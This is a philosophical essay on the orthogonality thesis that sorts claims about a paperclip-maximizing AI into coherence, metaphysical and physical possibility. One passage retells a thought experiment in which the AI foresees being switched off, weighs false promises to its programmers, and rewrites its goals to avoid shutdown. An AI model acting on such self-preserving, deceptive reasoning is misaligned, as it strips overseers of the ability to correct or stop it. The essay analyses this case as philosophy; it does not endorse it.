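# The orthogonality thesis and kinds of possibility: coherence, metaphysical possibility and compatibility with physical law

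## The orthogonality thesis and three kinds of possibility

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any ultimate goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as a warning against expecting a very intelligent machine to want what intelligent people want. He wrote, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary."

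"Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. Here one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, and almost every point represents an agent that could exist. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very dim system may lack the memory for complicated motives. A goal may also need to connect properly with the machinery that makes an agent's decisions, which takes some processing power. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Because of these exceptions, his fuller statement covers only "more or less" any combination.

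Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Many philosophers mean more than this by "rationality", and he illustrates the difference with a character from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. The man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still plan flawlessly, which is enough for intelligence in Bostrom's sense. If intelligence is defined to include good judgement about ends, the thesis becomes a different claim.

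An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. For example, a commuter wants a train ticket only to get to work. Bostrom's definition consists of little more than this contrast and the word "purposes."

His best-known example is an artificial intelligence whose only basic goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in its future light cone, the region of space and time that it could ever affect. If this paperclip maximizer were also superintelligent, it would reason about means far better than any human. It would neither hate nor love people. Money, factories, scientific knowledge and its own survival would matter to it only to the extent that they led to more paperclips. Could such an agent exist?

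### What "could" might mean

English speakers use "could" and "cannot" in many senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with a list of examples: nobody can be a married bachelor, nothing can travel faster than light, you cannot leave the palace (the doors are locked), and you cannot castle while your king is in check. Each is true for a different reason. Three senses matter for the orthogonality thesis.

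Philosophers usually explain them with possible worlds. A possible world is a way that everything could have been, down to the last detail. In one possible world you got up later today, and in another life never began on Earth. A statement is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, necessary if it is true in all of them, and contingent if it is true in some and false in others. Using this vocabulary doesn't require believing, as the philosopher David Lewis did, that the other worlds are as real as ours.

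Coherence is the weakest of the three senses. A description is coherent if it involves no contradiction, given what its terms mean. "Married bachelor" is incoherent, but formal logic alone can't show this, because one also has to know that bachelors are unmarried. Norton (2022), in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, makes the same point with a legless snake, which cannot be a quadruped even though nobody has written a formal logic of quadrupeds. A great many descriptions are coherent in this sense. *The Epistemology of Modality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the Earth being flat as an example of a conceptual possibility.

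Metaphysical possibility concerns how things could have been, given their natures. The standard example of something coherent but metaphysically impossible is water that is not H2O. The argument, which comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, is that the word "water" picks out a certain kind of stuff, and keeps picking out that same kind when we talk about how things might have been. Chemists discovered that this stuff consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and that composition is part of what it is to be water. A world whose lakes held some other clear, drinkable liquid would therefore have a lookalike in its lakes, and no possible world contains water with a different composition. Nobody could have worked this out by thinking about the word "water", so "water is not H2O" is metaphysically impossible even though reasoning alone would not expose a contradiction in it.

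Philosophers call a truth like this an a posteriori necessity, meaning that it could not have been otherwise but we need observation to discover it. Another example is that gold has atomic number 79. In the case of the orthogonality thesis, someone can understand the terms "intelligence" and "goal" and still miss a fact about the nature of intelligence that rules out certain combinations of the two.

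Nomological possibility, or physical possibility, is compatibility with the actual laws of nature. A signal that travels faster than light shows how it differs from metaphysical possibility. Our laws rule out such a signal, but the idea contains no contradiction. On the majority view, nothing in the nature of a signal rules it out either, so there might have been such signals if the laws had been different.

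So the question of whether a paperclip maximizer is possible is three questions: whether its description contains a hidden contradiction, whether the nature of minds or goals rules it out as the nature of water rules out water without hydrogen, and whether matter that obeys our physical laws could form one. Bostrom's wording shows that he has a particular sense of "possible" in mind, but people who use or attack his thesis often have another.

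### How the three fit together

Anything physically possible, meaning compatible with our physical laws, is also metaphysically possible, meaning that things could have been that way. Anything metaphysically possible also has a coherent description.

The outer step, from metaphysical possibility to coherence, has one awkward exception. Gareth Evans imagined someone who introduces the name "Julius" for whoever in fact invented the zip. That person knows without any research that Julius, if he exists, invented the zip, so reasoning alone rules out the opposite. But the opposite is metaphysically possible, because Julius could have become a salesman instead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such cases are more controversial than the water case, and they depend on names introduced in a special way. The orthogonality thesis contains no such names, so the nesting holds for its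 purposes.

Two rules follow from the nesting. Nomological possibility is the strongest kind, because it demands the most, and coherence is the weakest.

- **Proof carries down.** Whatever is possible in a stronger sense is possible in the weaker ones.
- **Disproof carries up.** Whatever is impossible in a weaker sense is impossible in the stronger ones.

If one set lies inside another, anything in the inner set is also in the outer, and anything outside the outer set is also outside the inner. If engineers built a paperclip maximizer, it would be compatible with physical law, since whatever is actual is, and so it would also be metaphysically possible and coherent. That would settle the matter for only one point on the graph, and the thesis covers nearly all of it. If a philosopher showed that planning well already involves caring about something other than paperclips, the description of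 a paperclip maximizer would contradict itself, and the machine would be impossible in all three senses.

Neither rule holds in reverse. A coherent description may still be metaphysically or physically impossible. If a physicist proved that no machine could shed heat fast enough to think at a superintelligent level, the paperclip maximizer would be physically impossible, but its description would still be coherent. Much of the confusion about orthogonality comes from people applying one of these rules in reverse, often without noticing that they have changed the sense of "possible".

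### Possible according to the laws

Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, describes what he calls the received view of physical possibility. On this view, a possible world is physically possible according to a theory if it is consistent with the theory's physical laws, and a state of affairs is physically possible if it holds in at least one such world.

The definition refers to a theory because nobody knows the final laws. It can't simply combine the best current theories, because general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics, strictly speaking, contradict each other. No world obeys both, so a definition that required both would make everything impossible. This probably matters little for a thinking machine, since the conflict appears where quantum particles meet very strong gravity, and no proposed computer would operate under those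 conditions.

What is physically possible also depends on what a law is. On the regularity theory, laws are just true generalizations about the whole of history, with no extra necessity behind them. George Molnar objected that this makes any kind of thing that never exists physically impossible. If there is never a river of Coca-Cola, then "nothing is ever a river of Coca-Cola" is a true generalization and so a law. Swartz, in *Regularity attacked / Necessitarianism defended*, accepts this result on the regularity theorist's behalf, and explains that "physically impossible" then means only that the thing never occurs. By the same reasoning, if no paperclip maximizer ever exists, paperclip maximizers are physically impossible. This view is consistent, but useless for deciding whether to worry about them. The debate over orthogonality needs a notion of law on which some things that never happen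 could have happened.

Norton, an empiricist who holds that we learn contingent facts about the world only from experience, has a more radical complaint. He proposes that the possible is what our evidence positively allows. Before the Apollo missions there was good evidence for the possibility of mountains on the far side of the Moon, because astronomers knew how mountains formed on the near side. Nothing we know rules out levitating wizards in some disconnected universe, but nothing supports them either, so on his account we have no grounds for calling them possible. He says physical possibility is empirical possibility of this kind. He also rejects metaphysical possibility as a separate category. He thinks the case of water involves only a discovery by chemists and a convention about a word, with no further necessity in the world. If he is right about that, the middle of the three senses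 reduces to the other two.

Gyenis shows that Norton's notion differs from the received one. His simplest example is an empty universe. The equations of every theory that physicists have treated as fundamental since the seventeenth century have solutions that describe a world without matter, so the empty world is physically possible on the received view. No evidence could support it, because gathering evidence takes observers and instruments. Gyenis sides with Norton, writing "so much worse for the received view". He thinks working physicists do not treat everything the equations allow as possible. Classical mechanics allows a ball at rest on top of a specially shaped dome to start rolling at any moment without a cause, and general relativity allows universes in which travellers return to their own past.

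His most striking case is a person asleep in bed. Quantum mechanics assigns an extremely small but non-zero chance to an observer finding the sleeper levitating above the mattress two seconds from now. On the received view, that chance is enough to make the levitation physically possible.

In the case of the paperclip maximizer, this counts against Norton's preference, at least for the present purpose. If the laws leave so much open, they hardly ever forbid the assembly of a bizarre arrangement of atoms. The received view correctly focuses the remaining doubt on whether any arrangement of atoms would *be* a superintelligent agent with that one final goal. Norton's notion is better suited to asking whether we have positive reason to expect such an agent, which is worth asking separately.

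Something can therefore be physically possible without being likely, or without anyone being able to build it. The laws of physics permit a journey from London to New York in under an hour, though nobody has yet built a plane that fast. They also permit the levitating sleeper, though one will never appear in the history of the universe. Bostrom warns that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal is easy in practice.

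### If the laws could not have been different

Metaphysical and physical possibility differ only if the laws of nature could have been otherwise, which some philosophers deny. Shoemaker's *Causal and Metaphysical Necessity* (1998) argues that a property is the property it is because of its causal features, meaning what it helps to bring about and what can bring it about. If so, it has those features in every possible world, and the causal laws that describe them are necessary truths.

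Bird (2005), in *The Dispositionalist Conception of Laws*, derives the result from dispositions. Let *D* be a disposition, *S* what triggers it and *M* the response. Inertial mass, for instance, is the disposition to accelerate in a certain proportion when a force acts. If to have *D* just is to be such that *S* would produce *M*, then anything that has *D* and undergoes *S* will show *M*:

∀x((Dx ∧ Sx) → Mx)

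That is a law, and since *D* has the same nature wherever it exists, the law holds in every possible world. Bird concedes that the starting equivalence has exceptions. For example, someone who swallows poison along with an antidote does not fall ill, though the poison is still poisonous. Bird concludes that many laws hold only when nothing interferes, which is how scientists already treat many of them.

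A natural objection is that we can easily imagine the laws being different. Shoemaker replies that we can just as easily imagine analysing water and finding that it is not H2O, and most philosophers no longer think this shows anything about water. Kimpton-Nye (2021), in *Laws of Nature*, explains how to redescribe what we imagine in the case of electric charge. If you imagine charges whose force weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square, then on the view in question you have imagined a different property, "schmarge", which obeys a different law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a good rejoinder from Kit Fine. It is presumably a law of our world that there are no schmarges, so you have still imagined a breach of one of our laws.

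In 1998 Shoemaker called his position, that the laws of nature are metaphysically necessary, "definitely a minority view". Kimpton-Nye still treats contingency as the orthodox view, but notes that a great many philosophers now reject it.

The size of the remaining gap between metaphysical and physical possibility depends on which version of necessitarianism one accepts. On the weaker version, charge must obey our law of charge, but other possible worlds have alien properties and alien laws. On the stronger version, every possible world has exactly our laws, so metaphysical and physical possibility coincide. A signal faster than light is then as impossible as water without hydrogen. Bird's earlier paper, *Strong necessitarianism* (2004), finds no particularly strong reason to prefer the weaker version. Both rules from the nesting still hold on the stronger version, which also allows a further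 inference that anything physics rules out is metaphysically impossible.

The weaker version changes little for the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom defines intelligence by what an agent can do, and an agent made of schmarged particles in a world with different laws might plan as well as any other. The stronger version makes it harder to argue, as people often do, that the maximizer is metaphysically possible because we can imagine it. If our laws hold in every possible world, calling the maximizer metaphysically possible implies that our physics allows it, so someone who relies on imagination alone is making a claim about physics without any physics to support it.

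## How to tell which kind of possibility a statement asserts

Writers on the orthogonality thesis seldom say which kind of possibility they mean, and some switch from one to another within a page. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing optimization in AI systems, defines the thesis as the claim that a system of any intelligence can have any final goal "without contradiction", which is the coherence reading. The paper then uses the thesis to explain why superintelligence is an existential risk. But a machine is only a risk if physical law allows it to exist, and a description without contradictions doesn't establish that.

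*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) contains a different mismatch. It presents the thesis as the claim that "in theory" an intelligent agent could pursue any goal, and it rejects paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic" on the grounds that evolved intelligence is tied to what an organism needs. That may be a good reason not to expect a paperclip maximizer, but it doesn't refute the thesis, because something can be possible in theory and still be unrealistic.

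Four questions catch most of these shifts:

1. What is the modal word? Look for "can", "could", "possible" or "in principle", and for any qualifier, such as "logically" or "in our universe".
2. What does the claim range over? It may cover every goal, almost every goal or a single bad one, and it may concern some possible agent or the agents that people could build.
3. Must the pairing last? The agent may need to have the goal and the intelligence only for a moment, or it may have to keep both for years.
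4. What does the author offer as proof?

When a statement's wording is vague, the argument for it is usually the best guide to which kind of possibility it asserts. Showing that the description of an agent contains no contradiction supports a claim of coherence, while calculating how much computation the agent would need bears on compatibility with physical law. Sometimes a statement asserts one kind of possibility and the argument for it supports another, in which case both are worth recording.

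### The thesis as a formula

Bostrom's statement has this form:

For almost every intelligence level *i* and final goal *g*: ◇∃x (I(x, i) ∧ G(x, g))

The diamond (◇) means "possibly" and ∃x means "there is some x". I(x, i) means that x has intelligence level *i*, and G(x, g) means that x has final goal *g*. In terms of possible worlds, for almost every pair of an intelligence level and a final goal, at least one possible world contains an agent with both.

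The kind of possibility determines which worlds are relevant. Coherence allows every world that can be coherently described, metaphysical possibility allows only those in which things keep their natures, and compatibility with physical law allows only those that obey our physical laws.

The order of the quantifiers "for almost every" and "there is some" matters just as much. Every lock has a key, but it doesn't follow that one key opens every lock. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page for the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that for any goal "there exists at least one possible agent" with that goal, and adds that the claim need not hold of each particular design. He lists separately the stronger idea that people could find one method of building advanced agents that would let them put in any goal they liked. Anyone hoping to build a safe AI would want such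 a method, but the orthogonality thesis could be true without it, since each goal might need its own design.

Moving the diamond to the front also changes the claim. "Possibly, for almost every level and goal, there is an agent" requires a single world that contains all the agents. A finite universe can hold only so many agents, so the claim could be false even if each agent were possible by itself. Nobody in the debate needs this version, but a loose phrase such as "all these minds could exist" can suggest it.

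Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, found a similar ambiguity in Bostrom's words "can freely vary". Under what they call the strong thesis, more or less any pair of intelligence level and goal is compatible in every environment. Under the weak thesis, more or less any such pair is compatible in at least one environment. The weak thesis is close to the formula above, because choosing a possible world includes choosing the agent's environment.

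Some writers use the thesis's name for a weaker claim than the formula. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis roughly as the claim that making a system very intelligent "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal. This denies only that any particular goal is necessary. Suppose every superintelligence had to have either knowledge or beauty as its final goal. Neither goal would be guaranteed, so the weaker claim would be true, but a paperclip maximizer would still be impossible.

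Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that the thesis may also be logically stronger than the claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals, since one possible bad goal would make that claim true. He adds that the formula contains no probabilities, so the thesis would still be true if superintelligences were very likely, though not certain, to be moral. It would then be much less useful for arguing that AI might destroy humanity.

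Bostrom also qualifies the thesis with "more or less any", but he doesn't explain how to measure this over an unlimited range of goals. Miller and colleagues take the phrase to indicate what we should typically expect to be possible, so a single counterexample wouldn't refute the thesis. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) raises the question of where the exceptions lie. Bostrom allows that systems with low intelligence may be unable to hold complicated goals, so some goals might also be incompatible with high intelligence. The thesis could then be true at most levels of intelligence but false at the highest, which are the levels people worry about.

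### Pairings that last

The formula has no place for time. Adding it produces two claims:

Momentary: ◇∃x∃t (I(x, i, t) ∧ G(x, g, t))

Lasting: ◇∃x∃t∀t′ (t ≤ t′ ≤ t + T → (I(x, i, t′) ∧ G(x, g, t′)))

On the momentary version, some possible agent has the intelligence and the goal together at some time *t*. On the lasting version, some possible agent keeps both throughout a period of length *T*, such as the time it takes to turn a planet into paperclips. The lasting version implies the momentary one, but an agent that has both at *t* may not keep them for all of *T*.

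Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that changes its own goals. It starts out less intelligent than a human and makes itself smarter in order to make more paperclips. On reaching human level, it realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would have no reason to believe it, because once it was safe it would gain nothing by keeping the promise. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. This serves its old goal, since it will make more paperclips with mixed goals than if it is switched off. Later it adds the flourishing of humanity. After a long time among thousands of equally powerful rivals, paperclips are only a small part of its goals.

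The mechanism works only if the agent expects to do better by its old standard, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly see. An agent far more powerful than everything around it has no need to impress anyone, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis applies to it. They present their cases as counterexamples only to the strong thesis.

Their cases also depend on the lasting version. The story allows a superintelligence that wants only paperclips to exist for an hour, even among rivals, but makes it doubtful that the superintelligence would stay that way.

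The usual argument that an agent would keep its goal is that it judges any proposed change of goal by the goal it has now. A paperclip maximizer would reject switching its goal to thumbtacks because the switch would lead to fewer paperclips. This gives the agent a reason to keep its goal, but doesn't show that it can. Bostrom puts the argument under his other thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar means. He presents it as a tendency with exceptions, including the case that Miller and colleagues develop, in which an agent changes its goals so that others can trust its commitments.

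The orthogonality thesis doesn't by itself imply that an agent's goals are permanent, though some writers include permanence in it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) treats an agent's final goal as a point moving through the space of possible goals, and considers where the point can come to rest. The orthogonality thesis then implies that most points are possible resting places. At the other extreme, the only resting place is the goal that an objectively true morality prescribes. There could also be an intermediate number, which would leave designers some freedom but not much. This reading requires goals to last, so it claims much more than the formula does.

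Which version of the thesis matters depends on what someone wants to use it for. If a superintelligence wanted only paperclips for one second and then changed its goal, the momentary claim would be true of it without giving anyone reason to worry.

### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom is fairly explicit that he means logical possibility. With a few exceptions, he describes each point on his graph as "a logically possible artificial agent", and he repeats "logically possible" in a footnote that explains what the thesis implies. "In principle" fits the same reading. He writes that *agents* can "freely vary" along the axes, so he is comparing different possible agents rather than describing a single machine whose intelligence could be raised while its goal stayed fixed.

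Bostrom's argument also fits the coherence reading. He writes that "one can easily conceive" of an artificial intelligence whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to make paperclips. Being able to conceive of something is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that its description is coherent. *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* criticises him for answering objections to the key premise, that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, without formally defending it. This seems a bit harsh if he is claiming only coherence, because answering alleged contradictions is a large part of what anyone can do to show that a description contains none. The criticism would be fair if he were claiming physical possibility, because the idea of an agent could survive every philosophical objection even if the agent needed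 more computation than our universe allows.

Bostrom claims more than coherence, though. Right after the sentence about conceiving, he writes that an AI with simple goals like these would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That is a claim about engineering, and the ease of imagining a sand-counter doesn't support it. He also says that his two theses together point to dangers in building a superintelligent agent, and those dangers depend on someone being able to build one.

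In the same footnote, Bostrom warns that installing a chosen goal may not be easy. The warning rules out the most ambitious reading of "possible", but it doesn't settle what he meant by the word, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. An agent might be metaphysically possible, permitted by physics, or buildable with great difficulty. These all fall between "logically possible" and "practically easy", and he doesn't address any of them there. The safest interpretation is that Bostrom asserts coherence and believes something stronger.

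It is harder to tell whether his pairings of intelligence and goals must last. He makes an exception for a mind that urgently wants to be stupid. If a pairing only had to hold for a moment, this mind would not be an exception, since for a while it would be both intelligent and eager to be stupid. Listing it as an exception suggests that he expects a pairing to last at least a little while.

### Armstrong's restricted thesis

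Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), is much more explicit. Stuart Armstrong was a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he begins by saying that the thesis, taken literally, is false. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals too complex for the agent to function, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. What remains is his restricted thesis:

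> High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals

The restricted thesis covers only high intelligence, because Armstrong thinks it is always possible to make an agent stupider. This also deals with the worry about the top strip of the graph, since that strip is all the thesis covers.

He describes the thesis as a claim about possible states, and declines to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense", which he says would be hard to define. His restricted thesis therefore covers only what an agent could be like at a given moment. When he argues later that superintelligences designed by people would not all drift towards the same few goals, he is defending a further claim.

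Armstrong splits "can exist" into two questions, whether an agent can exist in theory and whether we could build it, given that we could build an AI at all. In practice he uses three senses. The first covers every possible algorithm, including AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. The second is nomological and covers agents that "could actually exist in our world", whether or not anyone could build them. The third covers agents that humans could build. His abstract doesn't clearly separate the first two, because it includes AIXI among the agents that can exist in our universe, while the paper itself calls AIXI impossible in practice.

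His claims weaken as the kind of possibility gets stronger. He argues directly that the thesis holds for theoretical agents, and uses a thought experiment about an idealized designer to argue that it holds for real-world ones. For agents we could build, he says his results don't "prove" the thesis but do make it more likely, and he claims only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. He also makes this claim conditional on our being able to build such AIs. If human engineers can't build a superintelligence, the conditional is trivially true and doesn't show that we could build a paperclip maximizer.

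Armstrong misstates at one point what denying the thesis requires. He writes that to deny it is to assert that there is *a* goal which no efficient real-world algorithm could have. But he defends the thesis for "more or less any" goal, which allows for one impossible goal, so a denial has to claim that many goals are impossible. He gets this right when he discusses superintelligences, where he separates two rival claims. Incompleteness holds that no superintelligence we design could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence holds that all of them would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness alone is enough to contradict orthogonality.

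The Effective Altruism Forum essay *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong spends the rest of his paper arguing only against convergence, which it considers a needlessly strong claim. Armstrong does say his argument also works against incompleteness "in a weaker fashion", but the essay is right that he argues mainly against convergence. Someone who thinks that, say, a third of all goals are out of reach for any superintelligence we could design will find little in the paper to change their mind.

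### Yudkowsky's design space

On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls the thesis an assertion about "the logical design space of possible cognitive agents", not about what human researchers would want to build. This sounds like a claim about mathematical existence, such as the claim that some possible computer program plays perfect chess. But he also says he means the thesis to be "empirically-true-in-practice", and that it must not be true merely by definition.

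The two descriptions are compatible up to a point. The existence of a perfect chess program is a fact about a logical space, and nobody made it true by defining chess. But a program can exist in that space and be too large or slow for any physical computer to run, so "in practice" has to add something. The clearest sign of what it adds is his remark that it would count against the thesis if agents met special difficulties in continuing to pursue any goal except kindness to all sapient life. His version therefore requires that the pairing of intelligence and goal last, and that the agent can maintain it without unusual difficulty.

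Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. He imagines aliens who offer us enormous wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so the goal is tractable, meaning that a mind can feasibly search for ways to achieve it. The weak form says that for any tractable goal, some possible agent optimizes it. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or more complicated than the goal requires. It can be at least as good at making paperclips as a superintelligent version of you making them for the aliens' money.

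Yudkowsky also mentions an "ultraweak" version, without defining it, when he considers the argument that the space of possible minds is so vast that some of them must want paperclips. A sceptic can reply that some possible minds also believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may exist and still be feeble, or limited in how intelligent they could ever become. So the argument from vastness supports at best the ultraweak version, which seems to say that for any goal, some possible mind has it, at whatever level of intelligence that mind can manage. This version drops *i* from the formula, which removes most of what makes the thesis interesting.

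The comments under Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* show that confidence in the thesis can depend on which kind of possibility it asserts. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a dumb search running on unlimited computing power. He argued that it can't be if "can exist" refers to physical possibility, because physical systems probably have limited resources. The claim must then be that agents with any goal can use their resources efficiently, and he thought 99% confidence in that was "clearly crazy". Yudkowsky stood by the 99% and proposed that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about equally advanced in its technology.

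Christiano had been assuming a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as agents become more sophisticated. This explains part of the disagreement but not all of it, because he thought 99% was too high even if the agents only had to be half as efficient. He also noted that Yudkowsky's test covers a single goal, making paperclips, while the thesis requires the same result for any other goal. He thought that if orthogonality fails, it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

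The table lists the main versions and the evidence that each would need.

| Text | Reading | What it implies for the paperclip maximizer | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, the thesis as stated | Coherence, for almost every level and goal; probably has to last a little | Its description contains no contradiction | Careful analysis of "intelligence" and "final goal" that turns up no conflict |
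| Bostrom, on simple goals | What people could build | Easier to create than an AI with human-like values | Experience of building agents, or a theory of how they acquire goals |
| Armstrong, agents in our world | Nomological, momentary, high intelligence only | One could exist under our laws, if only briefly | An argument that respects limits on computation, memory and time |
| Armstrong, agents we could build | Conditional on our building superintelligence at all | High intelligence would do very little to rule it out | A method that people could carry out, for a wide range of goals |
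| Yudkowsky, weak form | Existence in a design space, for every tractable goal | Some possible design optimizes for paperclips | A specification of such a design; for a claim about practice, one that a physical machine could run |
| Yudkowsky, strong form | Nomological if "in practice" means real machines; lasting, with no special loss of efficiency | As good at making paperclips as an equally able agent working for pay | Comparisons of efficiency between agents with different goals and equal resources |
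| *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* | Denies that intelligence guarantees any particular goal | Nothing, since it could still be impossible | Two possible superintelligences with no final goal in common |

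## How to test whether an imagined agent is coherent

Taken literally, Bostrom claims that almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal is coherent, or free of contradiction. Testing a pairing means defining "intelligent" and "final goal", describing the agent in enough detail to make clear what it would do and why, and then checking whether any parts of the description contradict each other.

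The hard part is looking for a contradiction, because nobody has a method that finds every contradiction in an ordinary description. A failed search may only show that the searcher gave up too early.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes several senses of "conceivable". In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, he calls a statement negatively conceivable when reasoning alone can't rule it out, and positively conceivable when someone can form a coherent picture of a situation that makes it true.

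He also distinguishes conceivability at first sight from ideal conceivability. A statement is conceivable at first sight for a person who has thought about it and found no problem. It is ideally conceivable only if no amount of better reasoning would reveal a problem. The statement "a pig is flying" is conceivable at first sight, and almost certainly ideally conceivable too.

Fermat's last theorem shows that something can be conceivable at first sight without being ideally conceivable. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In 1990 nobody could rule out a counterexample, so one was negatively conceivable at first sight. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, shows that a counterexample was never ideally conceivable. Mathematicians in 1990 couldn't positively conceive of one either. They could imagine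 a newspaper announcing a counterexample, but newspapers make mistakes, so the mathematicians would only have been imagining evidence for one.

It is easy to make the same mistake with the paperclip maximizer. Picturing a machine that runs a factory and piles up paperclips isn't enough, because that picture also fits a machine that makes paperclips for a reward from its owner or as a step towards another goal. Picturing the maximizer itself means filling in what makes paperclips its *final* goal. It would melt down a million paperclips today to get two million tomorrow. It would turn down any payment that couldn't buy more paperclips, and it would keep making them after everyone who could use them had died.

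The details matter because parts that are coherent separately can contradict each other when combined. In a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher José Benardete, you are alive just before noon and face infinitely many grim reapers. One will kill you at 1:00 if you are still alive, another at 12:30, another at 12:15, and so on, with the time after noon halving at each step. Each reaper seems conceivable on its own. But you can't be alive at any moment after noon, because some reaper would already have killed you. And no reaper can have killed you, because you would first have had to survive all the earlier ones. Similarly, even if we can coherently describe a superintelligence and coherently describe something that wants only paperclips, that doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence that wants only paperclips is coherent.

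A claim that an imagined agent is coherent is a claim about ideal conceivability, since a hidden contradiction makes a description incoherent even if nobody ever finds it. In practice, the evidence is usually that someone looked for a contradiction for a while and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how long they looked and whether they imagined the agent in detail or left out the parts where a contradiction might be. Detailed descriptions that survive careful thought rarely turn out to be contradictory, but it can happen. Gottlob Frege had relied for years on a principle about classes when Bertrand Russell showed in 1902 that it led to a contradiction.

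Someone who knows no chemistry can conceive that water will *turn out* not to be H2O. But if Kripke is right, once we know water's composition we can't coherently conceive that it *could have been* something else. To be coherent, an imagined agent only has to be conceivable in the first way. Whether that is also enough for metaphysical possibility is a separate question.

### Thin and thick definitions of intelligence

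Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at means-ends reasoning, and he argues that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal, because the goal only determines what counts as success. A satnav can find the quickest route to a hospital or to the edge of a cliff, and its skill at finding routes doesn't favour the hospital. Given this definition, showing that the paperclip maximizer is coherent takes little further argument, because planning superbly and wanting only paperclips are different properties.

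Armstrong gives "intelligence" an even more minimal meaning. He would prefer to speak of "efficiency", and he asks only whether an agent can achieve its goals in a wide range of situations, whatever is going on inside it. He admits that the thesis may then strike some philosophers as too obvious to defend, particularly those who deny that there are objective moral truths.

A thick definition of intelligence requires good judgement about which ends are worth pursuing, as well as skill at planning. A paperclip maximizer is then unintelligent by definition, but this doesn't show that such a machine is impossible. A machine that could outplan all of humanity and wanted only paperclips would be just as dangerous under another name. Bostrom prefers the thin definition, which leaves out judgement about ends, because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system that fails every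 standard of good judgement might still greatly influence the world.

One way to check whether an objection depends on the definition of "intelligent" is to replace the word with "extremely good at predicting and planning". For example, "nothing truly intelligent would devote itself to paperclips" becomes "nothing extremely good at predicting and planning would devote itself to paperclips". The original may sound true by definition, but the replacement doesn't, so anyone who still believes it needs an argument that planning well requires good values.

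In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers presents the underlying disagreement as one between David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On the Humean view, a system with any degree of intelligence and rationality can have any values. On the Kantian view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational system would also be fully moral. Chalmers points out that if Kant is right and intelligence correlates with rationality, machines that design ever more intelligent machines would produce an explosion of morality as well as intelligence.

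Whether Kant's view conflicts with the orthogonality thesis depends on two links, one from intelligence to rationality and one from rationality to morality. Kantians are committed only to the second. If intelligence just means skill at planning, a Kantian can accept the whole of Bostrom's thesis and still hold that a paperclip maximizer would be irrational. The two views conflict only if a high level of planning skill requires rationality in Kant's sense, which is a separate claim.

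"Final goal" also needs a definition. Armstrong's informal test is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens to it has ice cream among its goals. The test is useful but too broad, because it also includes instrumental goals. From almost any starting position, a paperclip maximizer would protect its power supply. To tell whether that is a final or an instrumental goal, we have to ask what the maximizer would do if switching itself off led to more paperclips.

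### Hume, Parfit and Street

Hume imagined an agent with a strange goal in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched isn't going against reason. He thought that reason concerns what is true or false, while a passion such as anger doesn't represent anything as true, so it can't be false. On his view, we can call a passion unreasonable only when it comes with a mistaken belief, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there, or with a poor choice of means, and even then the fault lies in the belief.

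Hume doesn't describe his man in much detail, and filling in the details raises a puzzle. Destroying the whole world would destroy the man's finger too, so his preference seems to defeat itself. The puzzle disappears if he minds being scratched more than being annihilated. That preference is bizarre but not contradictory, and he could still plan to avoid scratches.

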